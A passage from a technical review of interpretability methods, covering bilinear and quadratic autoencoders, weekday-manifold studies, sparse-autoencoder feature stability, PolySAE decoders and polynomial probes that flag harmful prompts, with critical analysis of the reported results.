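|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.4 | 1 | −0.28 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 5) | 1.4 | 1 | −0.28 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The sum of squares has the same value at every point on the ring, and the third coordinate doesn't affect it. The difference of squares is positive where x₁ is larger in magnitude and negative where x₂ is, so it can detect one feature in the absence of another. In more dimensions, similar combinations give ellipsoids and more complicated hyperboloids.

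The last row of the table shows that x₁² + x₂² keeps growing outside the ring, so a high value means the activation has a large component in the plane, but not necessarily that it lies on the ring. The latent also can't show where on the ring an activation lies. For weekdays, it would indicate that the text mentions a day but not which one.

One rank-two latent can identify the plane containing a circle but can't reconstruct the circle, although Dooms and colleagues write that it can capture one. A point at angle θ on the unit circle has x₁² = ½ + ½ cos 2θ, x₂² = ½ − ½ cos 2θ and x₁x₂ = ½ sin 2θ. The latent for x₁² + x₂² recovers only the two constant halves, which make up half the squared norm of X = xxᵀ. The rest requires two more latents, one for x₁² − x₂² and one for x₁x₂. A circle therefore takes three quadratic latents, the same as the minimum for an SAE. The advantage is that one of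 the three identifies the whole plane, so finding it doesn't require grouping several latents.

### Reconstruction on Qwen 3.5

The team trained all three kinds of autoencoder on every second layer of Qwen 3.5. The quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite version and then the atomic one. Results on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this, although every method did much worse on Llama, whose activations are twice as wide.

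Dooms and colleagues take the ranking as evidence that concepts occupy several dimensions. But each hypothesis includes the stricter ones as special cases, so the extra freedom should reduce the error whatever shape the concepts have. A more surprising result in the 2025 paper is that passing 16,384 atomic latents through a bottleneck of 2,048 mixtures gave better reconstruction than using them directly, in all but the first layers. Manifolds could explain this, but so could overlap between the atomic latents, which makes their contributions to X̂ interfere. A mixing matrix can correct for that overlap.

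Bilinear autoencoders also had lower error than an ordinary SAE in most layers. The SAE's error had to be converted for this comparison, because a small relative error in x becomes about twice as large in xx^T. If an SAE loses 10 per cent of an activation's squared length, its error on the products is 19.5 per cent. The conversion is fair, but the SAE could use only 32 latents per token, while the bilinear autoencoders could use all of theirs. Each model trained for about 15 minutes on fewer than 20 million tokens, compared with the 500 million that Bhalla and colleagues used for their SAEs. The result shows that quadratic latents can reconstruct activations well, but not that they do so more efficiently.

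The team computed the eigenvalues of W_i for layer 18 to count the dimensions of each latent. Five dimensions captured most of the composite latents well. The quadratic version had the best reconstruction, but its latents consistently had high rank, which makes it the hardest version to interpret.

The low rank of composite latents is partly built in. A typical latent has an average of 16 terms, each of rank two at most, so it could use only about 32 of the 1,024 dimensions. Concentrating on five is still a real result, since the limit is much higher. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that low-dimensional structure doesn't emerge unless the model has to produce it. The experiment supports the view that low-dimensional shapes describe these activations fairly well, but it doesn't settle whether such shapes are the natural way to divide the activations.

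### Two latents from the viewer

The team published an online viewer for all 8,192 latents of a composite autoencoder. Each latent has a three-dimensional plot, made by projecting activations onto the three eigenvectors of W_i whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude.

Latent 190 responds to the word "for", with a positive value in "for instance" and "for example" and a negative value in other contexts. A quadratic latent can take both signs only if it has both positive and negative eigenvalues, as x₁² − x₂² does. An ordinary SAE would need at least two latents to mark both uses, since its latents can't be negative.

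Latent 384 responds to "de" in names such as Catherine de' Medici. In its plot, these tokens lie between the English "of" in names such as Joan of Arc and unrelated uses of "de". The team describes this as a concept that interpolates smoothly between two others.

The viewer's plots favor tokens far from the origin. The chance of including a token rises with roughly the fourth power of this distance, so a token twice as far out is about 16 times as likely to appear. This keeps the large cluster near the origin from hiding everything else, but it also makes unusual activations look common.

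The team picked the three latents in the paper's opening figure by hand. To counter this, an appendix shows six of the lowest-numbered latents, leaving out two that, like about 10 per cent of all latents, were active on most tokens. The team describes two of the six as mainly linear and four as clusters, so none is an obvious ring or smooth curve.

Dooms and Gauderis made a similar selection in the 2025 paper, choosing four of about 50 candidates after inspecting them for roughly an hour. Most of the candidate concepts looked linear, though about half showed some further structure. They also published the first four latents of their autoencoder without selection. One of these responds to words like "world" and "global" at one end and to "believe" and "think" at the other, and they suspect that the two groups share a subspace without any deeper connection. Pearce and colleagues had predicted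 such mergers for bilinear layers in language models.

### What squaring hides

Like a bilinear layer without biases, a bilinear autoencoder treats x and −x identically, because both give the same matrix xx^T. If the twelve months were evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, January and July would be opposite each other, and latents that depend only on position in that plane would have the same values for both.

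A squared latent responds equally to a direction and its opposite. Dooms and colleagues present this as an advantage when both directions encode one concept, since an SAE needs two latents to represent it. But in the toy models of superposition that they cite, opposite directions can represent two different features that rarely occur together, and a single squared latent would merge them.

The ambiguity is less serious in practice than the months example suggests, because it arises only between an activation x and its exact negative, −x. If all activations have a similar positive component along some direction m, then (m · x)(v · x) has the same sign as v · x, so a rank-two latent can recover the sign that squaring v · x loses. The ambiguity still complicates the usual test of an SAE, which is to put its reconstructed activations back into the model. With a bilinear autoencoder, researchers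 would first have to extract a vector from X̂ and choose its sign. The two papers report reconstruction error instead.

The 2026 paper also contains a theorem that quadratic latents are exponentially more selective than linear ones. For a direction w and a random activation x, both of length 1 with d coordinates, the theorem compares the chance that (w · x)² exceeds a threshold τ with the chance that w · x does. For τ = ½ and d = 1,024, the team estimates that the first chance is about 10⁻⁵⁶ times the second.

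The enormous gap arises because the theorem applies the same numerical threshold to w · x and (w · x)². For (w · x)² to exceed ½, w · x must be above 0.71 or below −0.71, while the linear latent only has to exceed 0.5. A typical value of w · x in 1,024 dimensions is about 0.03, so both latents are almost never active, and the quadratic one is active far less often. If the linear latent's threshold were also 0.71, the quadratic latent would be active exactly twice as often, because it responds on both sides. The proof also relies on a Gaussian approximation that fails this far from the average. The exact ratio is closer to 10⁻⁹⁰, but it still depends on the mismatched thresholds. An SAE can learn a different threshold, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer quadratic latents. The measured drop in density is better evidence that they are selective.

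### Does the model use the shape?

Dooms and colleagues did not test how changing a latent affects the model's behaviour, and they name this as the most fruitful next step. Bhalla and colleagues ran such a test on the manifolds they found in Llama. They moved activations step by step from the average for one value to the average for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly.

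In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined the weekday circle more closely, mainly in the same model, and concluded that it behaves like seven separate states. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved activations along it at constant speed. At layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. They argue that smooth behaviour so late in the network doesn't establish that the model represents anything between two days. Bhalla and colleagues had intervened between these two layers, at layer 19.

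Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between days on the circle represent the time of day, an obvious candidate for their meaning. They gave the model sentences that call for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. The team also used early and late times to derive a direction outside the circle's plane, and an equally large change in that direction moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day outside the circle's plane.

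The same study found that when a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, its activation moved towards the centre of the ring, along the line for one of those days. In one set of sentences, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43. This complicates the interpretation of ring-shaped latents in a bilinear autoencoder, because a latent that measures the squared distance from the ring's centre would fall by about 41 per cent and so would partly measure how definite the sentence is about the day.

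The surrounding text also moves the whole ring. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius. Removing the shift that all seven days shared in a given context reduced the scatter to 0.23. A quadratic latent has a fixed centre, so if the ring moves by 0.6 of its radius, the squared distance from the old centre ranges from 0.16 to 2.56 times the squared radius, a factor of 16. Qwen may behave differently from Llama, but a clean ring in a plot of similar sentences doesn't guarantee that one quadratic function fits the ring in ordinary text.

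Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays are an unusually discrete concept, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later. There is better evidence that models use some other manifolds. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* recounts a study by Gurnee and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the number of characters in a line on a curved manifold and twisted it to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The published latents of bilinear autoencoders still need a similar test.

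### Stable subspaces and unstable latents

If an autoencoder finds the features that a model uses, training it again should find the same ones. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. They matched each latent to its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder. The matched latents agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent, but the subspaces spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar.

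The figure is low partly because the measure is strict. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the matrices w w^T built from them have a similarity of only 0.49. In the 2025 paper, latents from different autoencoders scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but comparing an autoencoder with itself gave only 0.65 to 0.8, because its latents overlap.

The 2026 paper probably misprints the formula for the high figure, since the 2025 paper gives the right formula and reports more than 99 per cent agreement between runs from different random starts. The 2025 formula compares the complete maps from X to X̂, which don't depend on how the computation is divided among the latents. The 2026 formula compares tables of overlaps between latents within each autoencoder, so any two autoencoders whose latents hardly overlap would score near 100 per cent, even if they had learned entirely different things.

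Linear algebra also gives a reason to expect stable subspaces. X̂ is a linear function of X, and without penalties or limits on the matrices, the error of such an autoencoder is lowest when its latents span the leading principal components of X. Any rotation of the latents within that span gives the same error, so reconstruction determines the subspace, and only the sparsity penalty and the limits on W_i favour particular latents. Two runs should therefore find the same subspace, as two principal component analyses of the same data would. The latents differ between runs, which indicates that the extra constraints are too weak to single out one set.

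Ordinary SAEs have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30 per cent of the features were shared. They concluded that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features "truly used" by the model.

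A larger experiment had more mixed results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs, treating a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5 per cent. Removing the stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to rare word fragments and punctuation.

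The unstable latents together spanned a subspace of relatively low dimension that was similar from run to run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose features they knew. In a space of 32 dimensions, 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs still partly recovered the plane. With so many features in one plane, many different sets of directions fit the data about equally well.

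Bhalla and colleagues expect the same for manifolds, since an SAE can divide a circle into segments starting from any point. They compared several SAEs trained on Llama and found that, from one SAE to another, individual latents matched poorly but the arrangement of points on a given manifold was very similar.

So whether "true" features exist may depend on the part of the network. If independent runs keep finding the same direction, that direction probably reflects something about the activations. Within a crowded plane or along a curve, there may be no preferred set of directions, so it is more meaningful to look for the subspace. The digit classifier's eigenvectors had the same ambiguity.

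Dooms and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask which description is easiest to interpret among those that reconstruct well. Gerasimov and colleagues show a risk in relying on ease of interpretation. They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the latents were stable, but automatic interpretability tests could still give the latents high scores.

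Composite latents might be a compromise, because each has its own small subspace that people can inspect. If the three-dimensional spaces in the viewer reappeared in independent runs, they would be better candidates for real units than the matrices W_i. The stability figures don't show whether these spaces reappear, because they measure the similarity of either whole matrices or the combined span of all 8,192 latents.

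## Product terms added to sparse autoencoder decoders and to safety probes

Bilinear autoencoders replace an SAE's linear latents with quadratic ones. A more cautious option keeps a linear tool and adds higher-degree terms to it. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds products of latents to an SAE's decoder. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) adds products of activation coordinates to a linear probe that flags harmful requests to a language model. In both cases, setting the added terms to zero gives back the linear tool.

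### Too many products to learn separately

An activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct products of two coordinates (counting squares) and 11.5 billion products of three. A probe has a single output, so it needs one coefficient for each product, while a decoder needs a vector for each pair of latents. With 16,384 latents and GPT-2 Small's 768-coordinate activations, the pairs alone would require about 103 billion coefficients.

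Both teams therefore build the coefficients from a small number of directions. For the quadratic part of a probe, with coefficient matrix Q, this means

Q = Σ_r λ_r u_r u_r^T, so that x^T Q x = Σ_r λ_r (u_r · x)²

This has the same form as an eigendecomposition, but the number of directions is fixed in advance and they needn't be perpendicular. With 64 directions, the quadratic part has about 262,000 parameters instead of 8.4 million. Terms of degree k use (u_r · x)^k in place of the square and need no more parameters than the quadratic ones. However, the coefficients of the pairs are no longer independent, since changing one direction changes millions of them.

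### PolySAE's decoder

PolySAE keeps the encoder of an ordinary SAE, with about 64 latents active at a time. Let z be the list of latent values. The decoder computes weighted sums of them, a = U^T z, where the columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, and then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + C₁a + λ₂C₂(a')² + λ₃C₃(a')³

Here a' holds the first 64 entries of a (128 in the larger models), and the powers apply to each entry separately. The matrices C₁, C₂ and C₃ map the results to vectors of the same length as the activation.

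Squaring a sum creates products. Let s and c be the values of latents for "star" and "coffee", and suppose one entry of a' is ½(s + c) and another is ½(s − c). The difference between their squares is sc, which is zero unless both latents are active. If C₂ assigns opposite vectors to the two entries, the decoder adds one of those vectors, multiplied by sc. Koromilas and colleagues want such terms to represent "Starbucks" as a combination of "star" and "coffee", so that the SAE doesn't need a separate latent for it.

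They argue that a linear decoder cannot distinguish this combination from the mere presence of both features. A polynomial decoder can't fully do so either, because its only input is the latents. If a text about a film star drinking coffee activates the same latents with the same values, the decoder produces the same reconstruction.

The interactions are also more constrained than they appear in the formula. In all four models that the team tested, C₁ is a square matrix, so one can almost always recover the vector a from the linear part C₁a, and the squares and cubes depend only on that linear part. PolySAE is in effect a linear decoder followed by one fixed polynomial correction, and the term for "star" and "coffee" follows from that correction and the two latents' linear directions. The term also describes the autoencoder rather than the language model, unlike the interactions between latents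 that Pearce and colleagues computed from a bilinear layer's weights.

### Better latents, but not better reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs on one layer of each model, with three ways of limiting the active latents. They tested how well a single latent could classify texts, for example by language, topic or sentiment. The table uses the simplest limit, which keeps the 64 largest latents. Each cell gives the ordinary SAE's result first and the PolySAE's second. The F1 scores are averages over six datasets.

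| Model | Reconstruction error | F1 with one latent | F1 with five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 / 0.55 | 67.1 / 77.9 | 82.3 / 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 0.04 | 71.2 / 77.0 | 81.4 / 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 75.9 / 81.9 | 86.1 / 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 / 1.65 | 67.7 / 68.4 | 84.6 / 77.6 |

Across all 12 combinations of model and limit, PolySAE's average advantage was about 8 points with one latent and 5.5 with five. PolySAE seems to concentrate a concept in fewer latents, which helps anyone reading them one at a time. The team also reports that latent values for different classes were 2 to 10 times further apart, but doubling every latent value would double that distance, so the increase may partly reflect scale.

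The reconstruction results give less support to the idea of composition. PolySAE's error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the 12 combinations and lower in three. An ordinary SAE is a special case of PolySAE, so the best possible PolySAE would reconstruct activations at least as well. If activations contained much structure that only products could capture, PolySAE's error should have been lower than the ordinary SAE's.

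The better F1 scores are unlikely to come from size alone. On GPT-2, PolySAE has less than 3 per cent more parameters, and most of the extra ones are in C₁, which doesn't let the linear part compute anything new. The constraint on U is a more plausible explanation. In an ablation on GPT-2, forcing U's columns to be perpendicular raised the F1 score from 75.0 to 77.9 without adding any parameters. The ablation didn't include a purely linear decoder, which the constraint might help just as much. The classification test uses only the latents, which the encoder computes without any products, so the product terms could have helped only by changing what the encoder learned.

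### Composition or co-occurrence?

The strength of a product term seems to have little relation to how often its two latents are active together. Koromilas and colleagues measured the strength of each pair's interaction from the decoder's weights and counted how often both latents were active in a million web texts. The correlation between the two was only 0.06. For an ordinary SAE, they used the covariance of the two latents' values instead, and its correlation with the counts was 0.82.

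The correlation of 0.06 shows that interaction strength does not simply track how often two latents occur together, but the comparison with 0.82 for covariance is uneven. Covariance is computed from the same activations as the co-occurrence counts, so the two are bound to be related. Interaction strength is computed from the weights, and random weights would also give a correlation near zero. The team is especially interested in pairs that interact strongly but rarely occur together, but training has tested these pairs least, because a product affects the reconstruction only when both latents are active. The shared matrices give every pair some interaction, even if the two latents never occur together.

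The examples are more persuasive. Besides "star" and "coffee", they pair a latent for genetics with one for "mod" in "genetically-modified", and a latent for administration with one for the ending "-ers" in "administrators". To estimate how common such pairs are, the team had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of the roughly 292,000 pairs with noticeable interactions. Twelve per cent scored above 0.9 for matching the combined concept. However, the ratings were based on texts in which both latents were active, and such texts will often fit the combined concept whatever the decoder does. Comparing this rate with the rate for pairs with weak interactions would show how much the product terms contribute.

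Koromilas and colleagues also conclude that the learned interaction directions can steer a model, but their experiment didn't use those directions. For each of 27 concepts, they added the linear directions of two latents to GPT-2's activations and left out the product term. For 21 of the concepts, PolySAE's directions raised the target word's rank more than the ordinary SAE's did. With the latents for "Canada" and "oil", GPT-2 continued a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL" under PolySAE and "Trans Mountain pipeline" under the ordinary SAE. Both are Canadian oil pipeline projects, so adding the two linear directions was enough to combine the ideas in either case.

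Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, later tested whether adding up the separate effects of latents is enough to predict their combined effect on a model's output. They used existing SAEs with linear decoders. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed random subsets of them from the activation and measured how the output changed. They fitted two formulas to 256 subsets and used them to rank another 128 by predicted effect. The first formula added up a separate effect for each latent, and the second also included a term for each of the 120 pairs.

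Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the additive formula's ranking had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking, and adding pair terms raised this to 0.996. Replacing the pair terms with the same number of random three-way terms gave worse rankings in all 18 cases, so the improvement did not come from having more parameters. Interactions mattered much more when the team added combinations of 16 steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B, where pair terms raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

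The decoders were linear, so these interactions arise in the layers after the SAE. The study therefore supports using product terms to predict how several latents jointly affect a model's behavior, but it doesn't show that a decoder needs product terms to describe an activation.

### A safety probe that can stop early

The probe of Oldfield and colleagues averages a layer's activations over all the tokens in a prompt. From this average x it computes

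score = w₀ + w · x + Σ_k Σ_r λ_kr (u_kr · x)^k, for k = 2 to 5

A standard function then turns the score into a probability that the prompt is harmful. The team calls the model a truncated polynomial classifier (TPC) because the polynomial can be cut off after any degree and still work as a classifier.

Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because it optimises only the full sum, and the lower-degree terms may make sense only together with the higher ones. Oldfield and colleagues instead train one degree at a time:

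1. Fit a linear probe in the usual way.
2. Freeze it, add the quadratic terms, and train only those to improve the combined prediction.
3. Freeze the quadratic terms too, and repeat the procedure for each higher degree.

A developer can choose one degree for all prompts, based on how much computation the monitor may use, or start every prompt at degree 1 and raise the degree only while the prediction is uncertain. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the probe stops as soon as the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

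Early stopping often matched the accuracy of the full polynomial while using a small fraction of its parameters on the average prompt. For Gemma-3-27B, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and each higher degree adds about 344,000. If 5 per cent of prompts needed all five degrees and the rest stopped at the linear probe, the average prompt would use about 74,000 parameters, which is 14 times as many as the linear probe but only 5 per cent of the full polynomial. The absolute saving is tiny, though, because the full polynomial has 1.4 million parameters and runs once per prompt, while the model it monitors has 27 billion and processes every token.

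### Small gains on most models

The team trained probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to evade safety measures. The table gives F1 scores on the WildGuardMix test set of about 1,700 prompts, averaged over five training runs. The MLP probe has as many parameters as the TPC.

| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
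| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| TPC, degree 5 | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The TPC beats the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points and the MLP by 0.09 to 0.71. These differences are small for a test of this size. An accuracy of 88 per cent on 1,700 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points, although comparing probes on the same prompts is somewhat more precise. On Qwen, the extra terms gave the TPC a lead of 1.85 points over the linear probe on held-out prompts from the training collection, but almost no lead on the test set.

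Because the MLP matches the TPC in size, the table suggests that adding parameters through product terms helps about as much as adding them through ReLUs. It doesn't show that high degrees are needed, since the bilinear probe, which has only pairwise terms, comes within 0.1 points of the TPC on Gemma with a quarter of the parameters and scores higher on Llama. An ablation gives better evidence that several directions matter. With only one direction per degree, the TPC often failed to improve on the linear probe.

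The gains were larger on some kinds of harm and on unfamiliar data. On Gemma, the full polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe on requests for private information and on social stereotypes. The team also tested probes trained on WildGuardMix on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. The F1 score was 46.3 for the linear probe, 53.0 for an MLP with early exits and 57.7 for the TPC. The TPC caught more toxic prompts than the linear probe and raised fewer false alarms. Its advantage over the MLP is less clear, because it raised fewer false alarms but caught slightly fewer toxic prompts, and changing the decision threshold could have the same effect.

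Whether a probe needs nonlinear terms depends on the task. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested probes on whether two tokens in a text agree. Products suit this task because if two signals are each +1 or −1, their product is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't, while no weighted sum can separate the two cases. Probes with one added product of two weighted sums scored 17 to 20 points higher than linear probes in AUROC, the chance (in per cent) that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. The MLP hardly helped under standard settings, but it raised AUROC from 64 to 76 for gpt-oss-20b with a high reasoning setting. On the related task of predicting the success rate, the MLP deteriorated more than the linear probe.

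Polynomial probes are not the only monitors that spend more computation on hard inputs. *D²-Monitor* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a whole passage over many steps. A small probe passes a case to a larger one when its predictions fluctuate between steps. The paper reports a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than eight other monitors.

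*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to deployed probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In a cascade, the probe passes uncertain cases to a language model. Passing on 8 per cent of cases gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Part of the solution was to replace averages over tokens with maxima, so that a long text would not dilute the signal from a short harmful passage.

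Higher-degree terms don't prevent a harmful signal from being diluted if they are applied to an average over tokens. If 1 per cent of a prompt's tokens carry the signal, averaging reduces it to a hundredth of its strength, and squaring the average reduces it to a ten-thousandth.

### Is a pair of neurons easier to understand than one?

Oldfield and colleagues present the TPC as more interpretable than an MLP of the same size, because one can calculate exactly how much each pair of neurons contributes to the score. (By neurons they mean the coordinates of the activation.) For two different neurons i and j, the quadratic part contributes

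c_ij = 2 (Σ_r λ_r u_ri u_rj) x_i x_j

The team's example is a request for instructions on making a nuclear bomb. At degree 2, the probe for Gemma gives it a score of 18.11, which is clearly harmful. The two pairs of neurons that raise the score most, 4830 with 2483 and 4830 with 4916, add 0.005 each. Reaching the total would take about 3,600 contributions of that size, and there are 14 million pairs. The team acknowledges that these combinations are dense and not obviously legible to people.

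A product of two neurons is harder to interpret than a single neuron, even when the product is large. Interpreting it requires knowing what both neurons respond to, and a positive contribution can mean that both are high or that both are low. Two neurons may also appear to interact when the probe's score is nonlinear along only one direction. For instance, (x₁ + x₂)² contains the product 2x₁x₂ but depends on the input only through the sum x₁ + x₂.

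Whether two neurons interact depends on the choice of coordinates. Rewriting x₁x₂ as a difference of two squares, for example, leaves no product of different coordinates. Lee and Kondor prove that changing coordinates can turn a polynomial with few products into one with many, but doesn't change the number of directions needed to build it. They also show that polynomials up to a fixed degree are the only families of probes with finitely many independent coefficients that stay the same under every change of coordinates and shift of origin. These results support using polynomial probes, but not interpreting them one pair of neurons at a time. The TPC's 64 quadratic directions would be a shorter and more stable list to examine, for instance by finding the prompts that extend furthest along each one.

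Oldfield and colleagues suggest multiplying SAE latents instead of neurons. Ma and colleagues provide some evidence that latents are better units. They replaced the contributions of the 16 latents with random mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same total. In all 18 cases, the effects of the original latents were closer to additive than those of the mixtures. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive formula left about 2 per cent of the variation unexplained with latents and 12 per cent with the mixtures. A polynomial probe built on latents might therefore need fewer products, and each product would combine two latents that people have tried to label.
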